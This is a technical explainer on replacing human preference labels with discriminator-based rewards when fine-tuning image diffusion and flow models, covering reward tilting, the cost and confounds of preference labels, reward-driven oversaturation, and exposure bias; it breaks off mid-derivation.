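# Discriminator-based rewards in place of human preference labels

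## Background: tuning a generative model with a reward

Most image generators go through two rounds of training. In the first, a neural network learns from a large collection of existing images to turn random noise into a new image. In the second, developers let the network generate images, give each one a score, called the reward, and adjust the network so that high-scoring images become more common. The reward usually comes from a second network trained to predict which of two images for the same prompt human raters would pick.

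In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) trained a discriminator, a classifier that tells real images from the generator's own, and used its output as the reward. Their method, Discriminator-Guided RL (DRL, where RL is reinforcement learning), needs no human preference labels. Its goal is narrower than that of a preference reward because it rewards only closeness to real images.

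### From noise to an image

Diffusion models and flow models both learn by spoiling real images and undoing the damage. Take a real image x₁ and a field of random noise x₀ of the same size, and mix them:

x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, with t between 0 and 1

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the image. As t grows, the mixture moves in the direction x₁ − x₀, and the network has to guess that direction from x_t and t alone. Training minimizes the squared error of the guess:

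E‖v_θ(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Here v_θ is the network with weights θ, and E is the average over random images, noise draws and times. This is ordinary regression. Many different pairs of image and noise pass through the same x_t, so the network's best prediction is the average of their directions. Other mixing schedules exist, and diffusion models often predict the added noise instead of the direction. Wallace, Dang and colleagues start from a noise-prediction loss in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*. The choice matters little for what follows, because a simple formula converts one prediction into the other.

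To generate a picture, a sampler starts from fresh noise, uses the network to compute a direction, takes a small step in that direction and repeats, typically for some tens of steps. A text prompt or a class label such as "koala" enters the network as an extra input, c. Many models work on a compressed version of the picture to save computation. SiT, one of the four generators that Beltran-Velez and colleagues tuned, represents a 256 × 256 pixel picture with 4 × 32 × 32 numbers, 1/48 as many as in the original.

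The network produced by this first round is the base model. Its images follow a distribution p_base, and the real images come from a distribution q. In practice the two distributions differ, though they would be identical with unlimited capacity and perfect optimization.

Part of the gap closes at sampling time through classifier-free guidance (CFG). At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the label and one without (written ∅), and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

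v_cfg = v(x, ∅) + w·(v(x, c) − v(x, ∅))

Setting w = 1 gives the plain model. A larger w strengthens the effect of the label but usually reduces variety somewhat. Guidance can improve images considerably without any further training, so tests of a tuning method need to measure what it adds beyond guidance. Beltran-Velez and colleagues therefore compare models both at w = 1 and at the best setting they found for each model between 1 and 3.

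### The second round and its objective

Base models have well-known faults. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, list wrong object counts and colours, blur, artifacts, and violent or explicit content that the user may not have asked for. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, add distorted or duplicated limbs, and note that the training data is noisy and does not resemble what users type. The regression loss scores only the model's guesses on noised data, while a reward scores the finished picture.

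Tuning with a reward mixes two different jobs. One is to fit the model to people's tastes, for which no ready dataset exists. The other is to repair its output, restoring the well-formed faces and coherent objects that were already in the training images. Beltran-Velez and colleagues call it puzzling that the second job needs a reward at all, and their method is meant only for that job.

Suppose a reward function r gives every image x a number. Pushing the average reward up without limit invites reward hacking, where the generator drifts towards images that the reward function overrates. The standard objective therefore charges for drift:

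maximize over p: E_{x∼p}[r(x)] − (1/λ)·KL(p ‖ p_base)

Here p is the distribution of images from the tuned model, and the first term is their average reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(x)/p_base(x)) over the tuned model's images. It is zero when the tuned model matches the base model and grows as their distributions become more different. The number λ is the reward strength, and a larger λ weakens the penalty for moving away from the base model. Wallace and colleagues write β where this formula has 1/λ.

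The problem has an exact solution:

p*(x) = p_base(x)·exp(λ·r(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. We can check the solution by rewriting the objective in terms of p*, which gives (1/λ)·(log Z − KL(p ‖ p*)). Only the divergence depends on p, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when p = p*.

So the ideal tuned model is the base model with its probabilities reweighted, or "tilted", towards high reward. If two images are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 1, then after tuning at λ = 1 the one with the higher reward is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at λ = 10 about 22,000 times as likely. An image that the base model could never produce stays impossible whatever its reward. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because Z cancels it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, so values of λ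 are not comparable between rewards on different scales.

Real training only approximates this. For flow models, the probabilities in the KL term are too unreliable to use, so the usual procedure penalizes drift along the whole path from noise to image instead of at its end. The optimum is still p* if the sampler adds a suitable amount of fresh noise along the way.

### Two sources for the reward

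A preference reward model takes a prompt and an image and returns one number. Developers fit it to preference labels, each of which records a person's choice between two outputs for the same prompt. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B, given c) = σ(r(c, A) − r(c, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance that a rater picks A. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95 percent. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(c, winner) − r(c, loser)) over the dataset. The formula doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing A, so realism, fit to the prompt and a preference for saturated colour all contribute to the same score.

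A discriminator takes an image x and returns D(x), the estimated probability that the image is real. Its training loss is −log D(x_real) − log(1 − D(x_generated)), averaged over real images and images from the base model. The reward in DRL is the logit, log(D/(1 − D)), which is 0 at D = 0.5, about 2.2 at D = 0.9 and about −2.2 at D = 0.1. The logit estimates how much more likely an image is under the data than under the base model, which makes it a principled reward. Discriminators are best known from generative adversarial networks (GANs), where they train in alternation with the generator. DRL instead trains its discriminator once and then keeps it fixed.

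A preference reward model and a discriminator are both logistic classifiers, but they are trained on different labels. The reward model learns from people's judgments, while the discriminator learns from where each image came from, which is already known when the training set is assembled. Taste can still influence the discriminator through the choice of real images. If the reference photographs are glossy, the discriminator will treat gloss as a sign that an image is real.

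### Realism, and how to measure it

That last point follows from the definition of realism. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, counts an image as realistic if it is a plausible sample from a stated distribution. A scanned digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, is realistic as an MNIST digit but unrealistic as a natural photograph. For a whole model, realism is how close its samples are to a stated set of reference data. Realistic samples therefore need not look like photographs, and if the reference set consists of watercolours, a crisp photograph is unrealistic.

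An image's probability under the data distribution is a poor measure of its realism. Theis shows why with the example of a biased coin. If heads is slightly more likely than tails, the most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect something was wrong. Comparing distributions avoids this problem, because a model that produced only the most probable sample would not match the data distribution.

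People also don't always prefer the most realistic images. Xu and colleagues ranked six text-to-image models by human preference and by FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs (explained below), and found almost no correlation between the two rankings (0.09). Openjourney ranked first on human preference and fifth on FID. The comparison is rough because it covers only six models, and the judges saw images made from users' prompts, while FID was calculated on images made from captions of ordinary photographs. This difference in prompts may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat one ranking as a substitute for the other.

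Distances between raw pixels tell little about how similar two pictures look, so the usual measures first pass every image through an encoder, a frozen pretrained network that turns it into a vector of features. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are encoders trained on images without labels. SigLIP learned from images paired with text, and Inception-v3 from sorting images into classes. The Fréchet distance (FD) then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the real and generated features:

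FD = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^(1/2))

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower distance is better, and with Inception features the distance is called FID. Distances can be compared only when they use the same encoder. Beltran-Velez and colleagues report that the same untuned REPA generator scores 6.43 with Inception features, 31.2 with SigLIP, 63.7 with DINOv3 and 159 with DINOv2. The distance compares only means and covariances, and a single total cannot show whether a model's images are poor or lack variety.

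Precision, recall and coverage measure those two failures separately. All three use a ball around each image in feature space, whose radius is the distance to the image's k-th nearest neighbour in its own set.

- Precision is the share of generated images that land inside the ball of some real image.
- Recall is the share of real images that land inside the ball of some generated image.
- Coverage is the share of real images whose own ball contains at least one generated image.

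A model that produced one flawless golden retriever over and over would have perfect precision and almost no coverage.

### Four models of human preference

Researchers mostly use preference reward models, rather than new human raters, to measure how much people like a model's outputs. A reward model that is not used in training or checkpoint selection is called a held-out reward. Beltran-Velez and colleagues evaluated DRL on four held-out rewards.

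Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, a network pretrained on images and text, and trained and tested it on 136,892 compared pairs of images for 8,878 prompts. Recruited annotators first rated each image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked between four and nine images per prompt. Collecting the annotations took two months.

PickScore builds on CLIP, a network trained to give an image and its matching caption similar vectors. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the large CLIP-H version on choices made by users of a web application. According to *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which reuses the data, these users wrote their own prompts, compared two images and could declare a tie. The hired annotators behind ImageReward judged images they had not requested themselves.

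HPSv2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP model of size H. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected 798,090 choices from 57 contractors and used 645,090 of them for training. The loss compares the two scores in each pair using the Bradley–Terry formula. The dataset is unusual in a way that matters for a study of realism, because the annotators ranked some real photographs alongside generated images.

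Unlike the other rewards, Aesthetics v2.5 doesn't compare the image to a prompt. It uses SigLIP and rates how the image looks on a scale from 1 to 10, according to PyPI's *Aesthetic predictor v2.5*.

These models are useful but far from perfect predictors of human choice. Wu and colleagues tested three of them on pairs where random guessing would score 50 percent. On the ImageReward test set, HPSv2 got 65.7 percent right, ImageReward 65.1 and PickScore 62.9. On the HPSv2 test set, which covers a wider range of generators, HPSv2 got 83.3 percent, ImageReward 74.0 and PickScore 79.8. HPSv2 scored highest on both. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) describes how newer reward models often skip the fine-tuning and instead prompt a large general-purpose model that takes both images and text as input.

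The generators in the DRL experiments take one of 1,000 ImageNet class labels and no text. For the reward models that need a prompt, Beltran-Velez and colleagues used "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Matching such a plain prompt requires little more than a recognizable object of the right class, so most of what the scores can measure is how the picture looks.

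## What a preference label measures, and what it costs

Beltran-Velez and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on preference labels to repair a model's realism: the labels are expensive, and they mix realism with the labellers' tastes. The expense matters more in some domains than in others, but the mixing is a problem even when the labels are free.

### The price of a comparison

Three public datasets show roughly what large-scale labelling involves. *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on tuning generators that need only a few sampling steps, gives the size of Pick-a-Pic's second release, and the other figures come from each dataset's creators.

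| Dataset | Comparisons | Prompts | Who chose | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 | 8,878 | Annotators hired through a data-labelling company | Two months of annotation at market wages, amount not published |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 | About 108,000 | 50 labellers, with 7 checkers | 20 yuan an hour for labellers, 25 for checkers |
| Pick-a-Pic, second release | 851,293 | 58,960 | Users of a web application | Choices logged while people used the application |

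The number of comparisons overstates the amount of human work, because one ranking yields several comparisons. For HPSv2's training set, labellers ranked 107,515 groups of four images, with one labeller per group. A ranking of four images settles six pairs, which gives the 645,090 training choices. For the test set, ten people ranked each of 400 larger groups, which adds 153,000 choices. The full 798,090 therefore come from about 111,500 rankings. (The same arithmetic shows that the dataset's 433,760 items are single images, although the paper's abstract calls them pairs.)

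Wu and colleagues published hourly rates but no total. If each ranking took two minutes, which is a guess, labelling the training set would take about 3,600 hours and cost about 72,000 yuan in wages, or roughly 10,000 US dollars. Even at ten minutes per ranking, wages would be only about 50,000 dollars.

Besides wages, preference labels require time to design the procedure, screen annotators and check their work. Xu and colleagues spent months designing their labelling procedure. They tested applicants, rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and the other annotators, and had inspectors check every annotation. They began with 10,000 prompts and 177,304 candidate pairs and ended with about three quarters of those pairs, partly because tied images produce no comparison. Wu and colleagues tested each applicant on ranking 300 groups of images, hired 61 percent of the applicants,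 and rechecked at least a tenth of the work.

Logging the choices of ordinary users avoids most of this. *Human Preference Score* (2023), the forerunner of HPSv2, recorded which images 2,659 users of a Discord chat server picked from a bot's output. *Pick-a-Pic* collected choices through its own application, and its first release had over 500,000 examples. But researchers have less control over data gathered this way. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9 percent of Pick-a-Pic's examples used a prompt that occurred more than 50 times, although such prompts made up only 4.7 percent of the distinct ones.

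Labels are also noisy, so a developer needs many of them. In Xu and colleagues' tests, two annotators agreed on 65.3 percent of pairs, and two of the researchers agreed on 71.2 percent. If a share p of raters favours one image, two random raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 65.3 percent agreement corresponds to raters splitting about 78 to 22.

People agree less often about which image is better when the images are similar. Wu and colleagues measured 93.1 percent agreement when people compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2 percent when they compared it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Tuning depends on close comparisons because all the candidate images come from the same model. Accuracy also improves slowly with more labels. When Xu and colleagues raised the training set from about 1,000 prompts to 8,000, ImageReward's accuracy rose from 63.1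 to 65.1 percent.

Cost is a weak argument against preference labels for a team that can use labels others have already paid for. All three datasets are public, and so are the reward models that researchers trained on them. A team that wants to tune a text-to-image model can download ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 without collecting any labels itself.

Preference labels are harder to use in new domains. Beltran-Velez and colleagues point out that preferences are hard even to define for many kinds of data beyond images and video. For example, most people have no useful opinion on which of two simulated weather maps is better. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, note that even for images, covering many styles, concepts and kinds of failure takes a great deal of labelling.

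Reward models also become outdated as image generators change. The generated images in HPSv2's training set came from CogView2, DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, so the set contains no examples of errors peculiar to later generators. Researchers have kept collecting labels, and Chen and colleagues list a third version of the HPS dataset, from 2025, among those in wide use.

### One score for realism and taste

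The instructions given to labellers already mix several criteria. Wu and colleagues asked labellers to judge images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", weighing image quality against fit to the prompt, and told them that personal preference was welcome. Xu and colleagues asked for a separate rating of fidelity, which they defined as covering whether objects looked realistic, whether they were aesthetically pleasing and whether the image contained errors. Annotators also ticked boxes for particular faults, such as malformed bodies and blur. Xu and colleagues trained the reward model on the final rankings alone, so it received neither the fidelity ratings nor the fault labels.

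Suppose that two images fit the prompt equally well. We can then write an annotator's score for each image as

s = a·realism + b·inclination

Inclination stands for whatever raters favour for reasons other than realism, such as saturated colour or a glossy finish. The weights a and b determine how much each part counts.

In an invented example with a = 1 and b = 1.5, a realistic but plain image has realism 1 and inclination 0, so it scores 1. A less realistic, saturated image has realism 0 and inclination 1, so it scores 1.5. The plain image wins only σ(−0.5) ≈ 38 percent of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula.

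An analyst who sees only the choices can recover the difference in scores from that 38 percent, since log(0.38/0.62) ≈ −0.5, but can't tell what caused it. The same choices would result if raters cared only about realism and the saturated image were more realistic by 0.5.

Preference labels can identify an image's score s (up to a constant), but collecting more of them wouldn't separate its realism part from its inclination part. Adding any function g(x) to the realism part and subtracting it from the inclination part leaves every score, and therefore every predicted choice, unchanged. Separating the two parts requires information beyond the choices, such as independent ratings of realism or a set of real images for comparison.

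Tuning then magnifies a preference that may have been mild. If the base model is equally likely to produce the two images in the example, the ideal tuned model produces the saturated one about 1.6 times as often as the plain one at reward strength λ = 1, and 148 times as often at λ = 10. If the reward were for realism alone (b = 0), the tuned model would produce the plain image more often at any reward strength.

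The weights also differ between people. *Personalize at Test Time* takes the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most comparisons, fits a personalized reward to each, and tests it on 50 held-out choices from that user. A shared reward model can learn only some average of these users' preferences.

### Why the two parts separate during tuning

Realism and inclination may be indistinguishable in the training pairs. HPSv2's labellers compared images from different generators, and a better generator is likely to produce both more accurate anatomy and more attractive colour. If inclination equalled realism in every training image, the score in the example would be 2.5 times realism, and a reward network that responded only to colour would fit the labels as well as one that responded only to anatomy. Colour is probably also easier for a network to learn than anatomy, which can require counting fingers.

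Tuning compares images from one generator, and there the relation can be quite different. Suppose that realism and inclination follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the base model's images, each with variance 1, and that their correlation is ρ. Reweighting the distribution by exp(λs), as ideal tuning does, changes the two averages as follows:

change in realism = λ·(a + b·ρ)

change in inclination = λ·(b + a·ρ)

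Suppose a = 1 and b = 1.5, as before, and λ = 1. When ρ = 0.8, average realism rises by 2.2 and average inclination by 2.3. When ρ = −0.8, inclination rises by 0.7 but realism falls by 0.2. The average score rises in both cases, so a developer who watches only the reward curve can't tell the two cases apart. Realism falls whenever ρ is below −a/b, which is about −0.67 here.

A negative correlation between preference and realism is plausible once a generator is already good. Improving a model that makes muddy, malformed pictures may increase both, but if the colours already match those of photographs, making them stronger makes the pictures less realistic. Although real images don't follow a Gaussian distribution, the calculation gives a reason to expect that the same reward could make a weak model more realistic and a strong one less so.

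### Evidence about taste

The most specific claims about annotators' tastes concern colour. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, write that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images and PickScore to purple ones. They state this while reviewing earlier work, not as an experimental result, so it is weak evidence on its own. They also argue that a highly realistic candid snapshot can get a low preference score because it isn't attractive.

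Wu and colleagues' data offer some support for the point about snapshots. The real photographs in their test set are everyday scenes from COCO, a collection of captioned pictures. When comparing a photograph with a DALL·E 2 image, two raters agreed 67.3 percent of the time. By the agreement formula above, this corresponds to about 79 percent of raters favouring the same image. If the split varied from pair to pair, the photographs' average share of the votes must have been lower. Photographs therefore won at most about four comparisons in five, and possibly far fewer. That limit is surprisingly low if raters were judging only realism, because generators of that period often made visible mistakes. Some raters may have chosen the generated image because it fitted the caption better.

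Ye and colleagues' own results are mixed. They tuned the image generator FLUX.1-dev to get past detectors of synthetic images, and tested it with and without a language model that rewrites the user's prompt. AI judges compared its images with real photographs and chose the more realistic-looking one in each pair. With rewriting, the tuned model's win rate rose from 43.4 to 50.2 percent, but its PickScore fell from 23.58 to 21.75 and its score on HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, fell from 31.87 to 28.24.

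The more convincing images thus got lower preference scores, but rewriting a prompt changes an image's content as well as its realism. Without rewriting, tuning the generator raised its win rate against photographs from 12.6 to 43.4 percent and its HPSv2.1 score slightly, from 31.21 to 31.87, so realism and preference scores don't always conflict.

### A rising score and collapsing images

Experiments that tune a model directly on a preference reward are more informative. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with HPSv2 as the reward. The HPSv2 score kept rising, but from around training step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward as the reward, the images instead drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The generator, prompts and training method were the same, which suggests that the choice of reward determined the direction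 of the drift.

Other scores from the HPSv2 run also moved in opposite directions. On UniGenBench, which tests whether images follow detailed prompts, the score fell from 61.3 to 58.8. On GenEval, which checks details such as object counts, colours and positions, it fell from 62.9 to 59.3. But PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34 and an aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20. Wang and colleagues had used none of those three in training. Several preference scores can therefore rise together while the images get worse at matching the prompt. The two falling scores don't measure realism, so they don't show how much of it the model lost.

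Wang and colleagues blame the optimizer for much of the damage. Their training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates eight images for a prompt and scores them. It then subtracts the group's mean score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from an image. If the eight scores are almost identical, their standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it makes trivial differences push the model as strongly as large ones would.

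To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other seven images it outscored. The drift towards darkness became much weaker. Since the reward model was unchanged, at least part of the failure must have come from how the training method used the scores.

The explanation is incomplete, though. GRPO normalizes win rates in the same way, and eight images without ties always have the same set of win rates, however close their scores were, so small score differences still have their full effect on training. Win rates may instead help by limiting the influence of a single image with an extreme score. Normalization explains the strength of the training updates, but not why one reward leads to saturated images and another to dark ones.

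### Which defects the scores miss

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards for tuning the Janus-Pro family of generators: HPSv2, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, a model that judges fit to the prompt, and HPSv2 combined with the detector. Each run was planned for about 3,000 steps.

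Training with HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colour, and the measurements for that run started to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training with the object detector and the prompt-fit model led to simpler scenes built around a central object. Under all the rewards, the images contained distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies. The object detector doesn't score how much people like an image, so taste alone can't explain these defects. Training doesn't discourage a defect that the reward fails to penalise, wherever the reward comes from.

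Hong and colleagues then tested how well existing reward models detect such defects, using 202 pairs in which one image had visible artifacts and the other had none. Random guessing would usually pick the clean image in 87 to 115 pairs. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108, which is no better than guessing. An aesthetic predictor did so in only 84, which suggests that it slightly favoured the flawed images. ImageReward did better, with 133 correct and 7 ties.

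Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the tuned models' images for realism and aesthetics on a benchmark called WISE. The results differ between the two sizes of Janus-Pro, which have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. ArtifactReward in the table is their own addition, a vision-language model whose instructions they optimized on about 200 images with and without artifacts.

| Generator | Reward in tuning | Realism | Aesthetics |
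|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | None | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Janus-Pro 1B | HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Janus-Pro 1B | HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | None | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | HPSv2 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Tuning on HPSv2 made the smaller, weaker model's images more realistic and more attractive, but it made the larger model's images more attractive and less realistic. This fits the Gaussian example, where the two parts rise together in a weak model and diverge in a stronger one. However, two generators and an AI judge are weak evidence for a general rule. Tuning the larger model on HPSv2 together with the object detector raised both ratings, to 0.570 for realism and 0.676 for aesthetics.

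Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 raised realism and lowered aesthetics at both sizes. There was therefore a trade-off between the two at this point in training, and using HPSv2 alone had favoured aesthetics. The result also matters for labelling costs, because about 200 images labelled for one narrow fault provided a training signal missing from HPSv2's hundreds of thousands of general preferences.

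### The winner of two flawed images

Even a rater with no interest in colour or gloss can only choose between the images on offer. Chen and colleagues show pairs from Pick-a-Pic's second release in which some of the preferred images have visible local defects and others have unnatural colour throughout. Each is better than its partner, but none is a good example of what a generator should produce.

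The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so it makes the same prediction for a pair scored 4 and 3 as for a pair scored −3 and −4. A label doesn't show whether both images are good or both are bad. Chen and colleagues argue that this is a particular problem for methods that train directly on pairs, such as Wallace and colleagues' direct preference optimization. These methods make the winner more likely relative to the loser, even when the winner has a defect such as a hand with six fingers.

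A separate reward model partly avoids this problem. It learns from many overlapping comparisons, which can place all the images for a prompt on a common scale, and tuning can then aim for a higher score than that of the best image any rater saw. But the labels don't directly cover images above that score, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

Including real images in the comparisons gives the scale a better upper end. HPSv2 did this for the 28,172 training prompts that came from COCO captions, about 26 percent of the total. Wang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both still saw oversaturation when they tuned on HPSv2. Raters can see from a real photograph what realism looks like and still prefer the more colourful picture beside it.

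### What only people can supply

Preference labels do contain information about realism. Beltran-Velez and colleagues accept that annotators prefer well-formed faces, which are also a feature of real images. Malformed bodies were the most common fault in Xu and colleagues' data, averaging about 21 percent across prompt categories, so annotators had many chances to mark them down. ImageReward's 133 correct choices out of 202 are well above chance, and HPSv2 made the smaller Janus-Pro more realistic. In the formula, a is greater than zero, but nobody can tell from the labels how large it is.

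Labels also measure average preference quite well. On Wu and colleagues' test set, one person's choices predicted another's 78.1 percent of the time, while HPSv2 reached 83.3 percent. HPSv2 was trained on data from many labellers, so it could learn their shared tendencies and average out some individual quirks.

For many purposes, a developer wants that average. Inclination confounds a measure of realism, but it is useful when the goal is to please people. Someone who orders a fantasy illustration may want stronger colour than any photograph has. Wu and colleagues mention logos and graphic design as fields with their own criteria, which their dataset doesn't cover. A model could learn what logos look like from existing ones, but a client would still have to say which of two new logos suits the company.

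Some judgements also concern what a model should not show. Xu and colleagues told their annotators to rank a less toxic image above a more toxic one even if the toxic image fitted the prompt better. A reward for realism can't enforce that rule, because a photograph of real violence is as realistic as any other photograph. Someone would first have to remove such pictures from the reference set, and choosing which to remove also takes human judgement.

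## Why a model trained on real data can still lack realism

Image generators train on a great many photographs of hands, nearly all of which show five fingers in the usual places. Yet fine-tuning on human preferences still improves the hands they generate. Perfect training would reproduce the data distribution, so there must be room for improvement because actual training only approximates it.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues compare real images with a model's images using a function r(x), which scores some property of an image between 0 and 1, such as whether its hands are well formed. The average score is E_q[r] over real images and E_p[r] over the model's images. They argue that these averages can be far apart even when the training loss is almost as low as it can go, both because training tests the network on the wrong inputs and because squared error is a poor measure of what makes a hand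 look right.

### States that training never visits

The network trains only on mixtures of real images and noise, which follow a distribution q_t at time t. During sampling, each step starts where the previous one ended, so the inputs follow the model's own distribution, p_t. A small early error can move the sample to a region where q_t is low. The network had few training examples from that region, so its mistakes there hardly affected the loss. Those mistakes then move the sample further from the training distribution.

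Robots that learn by copying recordings of an expert have the same weakness, because the recordings rarely include recoveries from a mistake. In diffusion models, the problem is called exposure bias. Ning, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, traced it to the prediction error at each sampling step. They reduced it without retraining by scaling down the network's output during sampling.

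*Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers added noise to small ImageNet pictures, ran the sampler backwards for the same number of steps, and compared the results with the originals. The difference grew greatly with the number of steps. Some of that growth would occur even with a perfect network, because heavy noise destroys details that cannot be recovered.

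Beltran-Velez and colleagues show how errors can build up with a one-dimensional example. Suppose that the real data are single numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. With the mixing schedule used earlier, the mixtures at time t have standard deviation

ρ(t) = √(t²τ² + (1 − t)²)

The correct direction of movement, or velocity, is v*(x, t) = x·ρ′(t)/ρ(t). Now suppose that the network has learned a slightly different velocity:

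v(x, t) = v*(x, t) + √ε·x/ρ(t)

Over the training mixtures, x/ρ(t) has variance 1, so the mean squared error is exactly ε at every t. But the extra term pushes every sample outwards, and the push is stronger for samples that are already too far out. The variance of the generated samples becomes too large by a factor of

k(t) = exp(2√ε·∫₀ᵗ du/ρ(u))

Over the states that the sampler actually visits, the mean squared error is therefore ε·k(t) instead of ε.

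If τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, which is about 1 percent of the mean squared velocity over most of the path, then k is about 2.9 by the end of sampling. The error has therefore nearly tripled, and the samples are spread 1.7 times as widely as the data. If r is 1 for numbers within two standard deviations of the real mean and 0 otherwise, r averages 0.95 for the real data but only 0.76 for the generated samples.

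For small τ, the samples are spread too widely by a factor of roughly (2/τ)^√ε. This factor grows without limit as τ shrinks, so no positive training error is small enough to guarantee a good result for every dataset. But it grows slowly, so a drastic failure of this kind needs an extraordinarily narrow data distribution. At ε = 0.01, for example, τ would have to be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the samples to be spread ten times too widely.

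Proposition 3.1 in the DRL paper assumes a fixed data distribution, some regularity conditions, and a region of image space where r is at most η, such as a region of pictures with mangled hands. Then for any positive ε and δ, there is a velocity field whose mean squared training error never exceeds ε but whose samples have an average r of at most η + δ, however high the average r is for real images.

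The proof uses a thin shell that initially surrounds nearly all the samples and then shrinks into the bad region. The velocity is correct except in the shell itself, where it pushes samples along with the shell's motion. The shrinking shell therefore sweeps the sampler's trajectories into the bad region. But the training mixtures follow the correct distribution, so few of them are in the shell at any moment, and the error adds almost nothing to the loss.

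Such a field has to change abruptly at the edges of the shell. Making the shell ten times thinner cuts the bound on the training error tenfold but makes the velocity change ten times as steeply. *Error Bounds for Flow Matching Methods* (2023) proves a bound on the distance between the generated and real distributions that is proportional to the root-mean-square training error, multiplied by an exponential in the steepness of the learned field. A low enough loss therefore guarantees that the distributions are close if the network is known to be smooth. A large network may be so steep that the bound is useless in practice.

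### Small errors in velocity, large errors in hands

Suppose that training could somehow eliminate the mismatch and keep the velocity error below ε at every point and every time. (Here ε is the size of the error, not its square.) Proposition 3.2 shows how much the property could still differ:

|E_p[r] − E_q[r]| ≤ ε·L_r·(e^{L_v} − 1)/L_v

L_v is the Lipschitz constant of the correct velocity, and L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the property. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can change per unit of distance.

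The bound comes from comparing two samples that start from the same noise, one moving with the correct velocity and the other with the learned velocity. The distance between them grows at a rate of at most ε plus L_v times the current distance, so by the end of sampling they are at most ε·(e^{L_v} − 1)/L_v apart. Multiplying this maximum distance by L_r gives the largest possible difference in the property.

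Suppose L_v = 2 and L_r = 50, which are invented values. The factor (e² − 1)/2 is then about 3.2, and r could change from 0 to 1 over a distance of only 0.02. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, we need ε below 0.05/(50 × 3.2) ≈ 0.0003. Training minimizes squared error, which would have to be below about 10⁻⁷.

Properties such as well-formed hands probably have a very large L_r, because ordinary distance between images has little to do with anatomy. In a 256 × 256 colour picture with values between 0 and 1, brightening the whole picture by 0.02 moves it a distance of about 8.9, while changing just 100 pixels by 0.5 in all three colours moves it about 8.7. The squared error is therefore almost the same for both changes, even though few people would notice the brightening and 100 pixels may be enough to erase a finger or add a sixth.

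Compressing the picture first doesn't necessarily help, since distances between compressed pictures may not reflect anatomical differences either. The decoder that restores the full picture can also add errors. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that accuracy in the compressed space controls only part of the error in the decoded output.

Proposition 3.2 gives only an upper bound, so a model with an error well above 0.0003 might still draw good hands. But Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove that the product L_r·ε can't be removed from the bound. If L_r·ε is below 1, they can construct a velocity error and a property for which the gap is at least L_r·ε/2, even when the noise and the data both follow standard normal distributions. With L_r = 50 and ε = 0.001, the gap is at least 0.025.

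In their construction, however, the error shifts every sample towards a higher value of the property. A real network's errors are unlikely to be so consistent, and shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

A variant of the proposition gives the same bound using the average error over the states that the sampler visits. Measuring errors on those states would therefore remove the mismatch but not reduce L_r.

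### Noise in the training signal

Reaching a very small ε is also hard because the training targets are noisy. Each example supplies the direction Y = x₁ − x₀ for a single pair of image and noise, while the correct velocity v* is an average over many pairs. If ξ = Y − v* is the deviation from that average, the gradient from one example is

g = 2Jᵀ(v_θ − v*) − 2Jᵀξ

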